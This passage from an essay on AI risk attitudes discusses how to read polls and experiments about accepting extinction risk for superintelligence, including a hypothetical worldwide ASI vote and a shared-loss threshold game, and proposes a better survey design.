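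These answers don't show how risk-averse anyone is. A person who thinks success would be worth 1.5 times the status quo has a cutoff of 33% without any further risk aversion, so they should oppose building AI if they put the risk at 50%. A much more cautious person with a cutoff of 10% should support it if they put the risk at 5%.

Polls about the pace of AI are even harder to interpret. In the survey reported in November 2026, some of the AI researchers who favored slowing or stopping frontier development may have feared extinction, while others may have worried about jobs, war or surveillance. Their answers also don't show what benefits they expected to lose.

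A question about attitudes to risk has to specify the probabilities. *Should we build ASI* does this by asking people to imagine a worldwide vote on artificial superintelligence, which developers may build only if a majority votes yes. Building it would bring a 90% chance of a utopia in which medicine has cured all diseases, people can live as long as they want, and everyone is richer than the richest person today, and a 10% chance that every human dies.

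A yes vote implies a cutoff above 10%, and a no vote implies one below. By the earlier calculations, a 33-year-old who expected to live 1,400 years and had a fairly low ceiling on the value of a long life (κ = 1/20) would vote yes, since their cutoff is 15%. A person with γ = 3 who cared only about the extra wealth would vote no. But the question combines wealth with health and longer life, so a yes vote doesn't show which of them people want enough to risk extinction. It also leaves voters to imagine what would happen without superintelligence. The disease experiments suggest that results could change if the question put extinction first.

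When people share an outcome, their behavior isn't a much better guide to their attitude to risk than polls are. Rheinberger and Treich describe a game in which six players each start with €40. Over ten rounds they must pay a total of at least €120 into a common fund, or face a 90% chance of losing whatever they have left. Each player keeps €20 for certain if everyone pays €2 a round, but only €4 on average if nobody pays. Only half of the ten groups raised enough money, though groups in later experiments did much better when players could communicate. The groups that failed didn't necessarily like risk, since their players may have doubted that the others would pay. For the same reason, a race to build AI doesn't prove that the public, or even the people racing, accept the danger.

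A more useful survey would vary the risk from well below 1% to 50% and offer higher income and longer life separately. It would also ask the same people about a gamble with only their own lives and about one that everyone shares. Someone who would accept a 10% risk for themselves but only a 5% risk for humanity might especially want to avoid many deaths at once, or might object to deciding for other people. Asking about a gamble that everyone else had already agreed to would help tell these motives apart.
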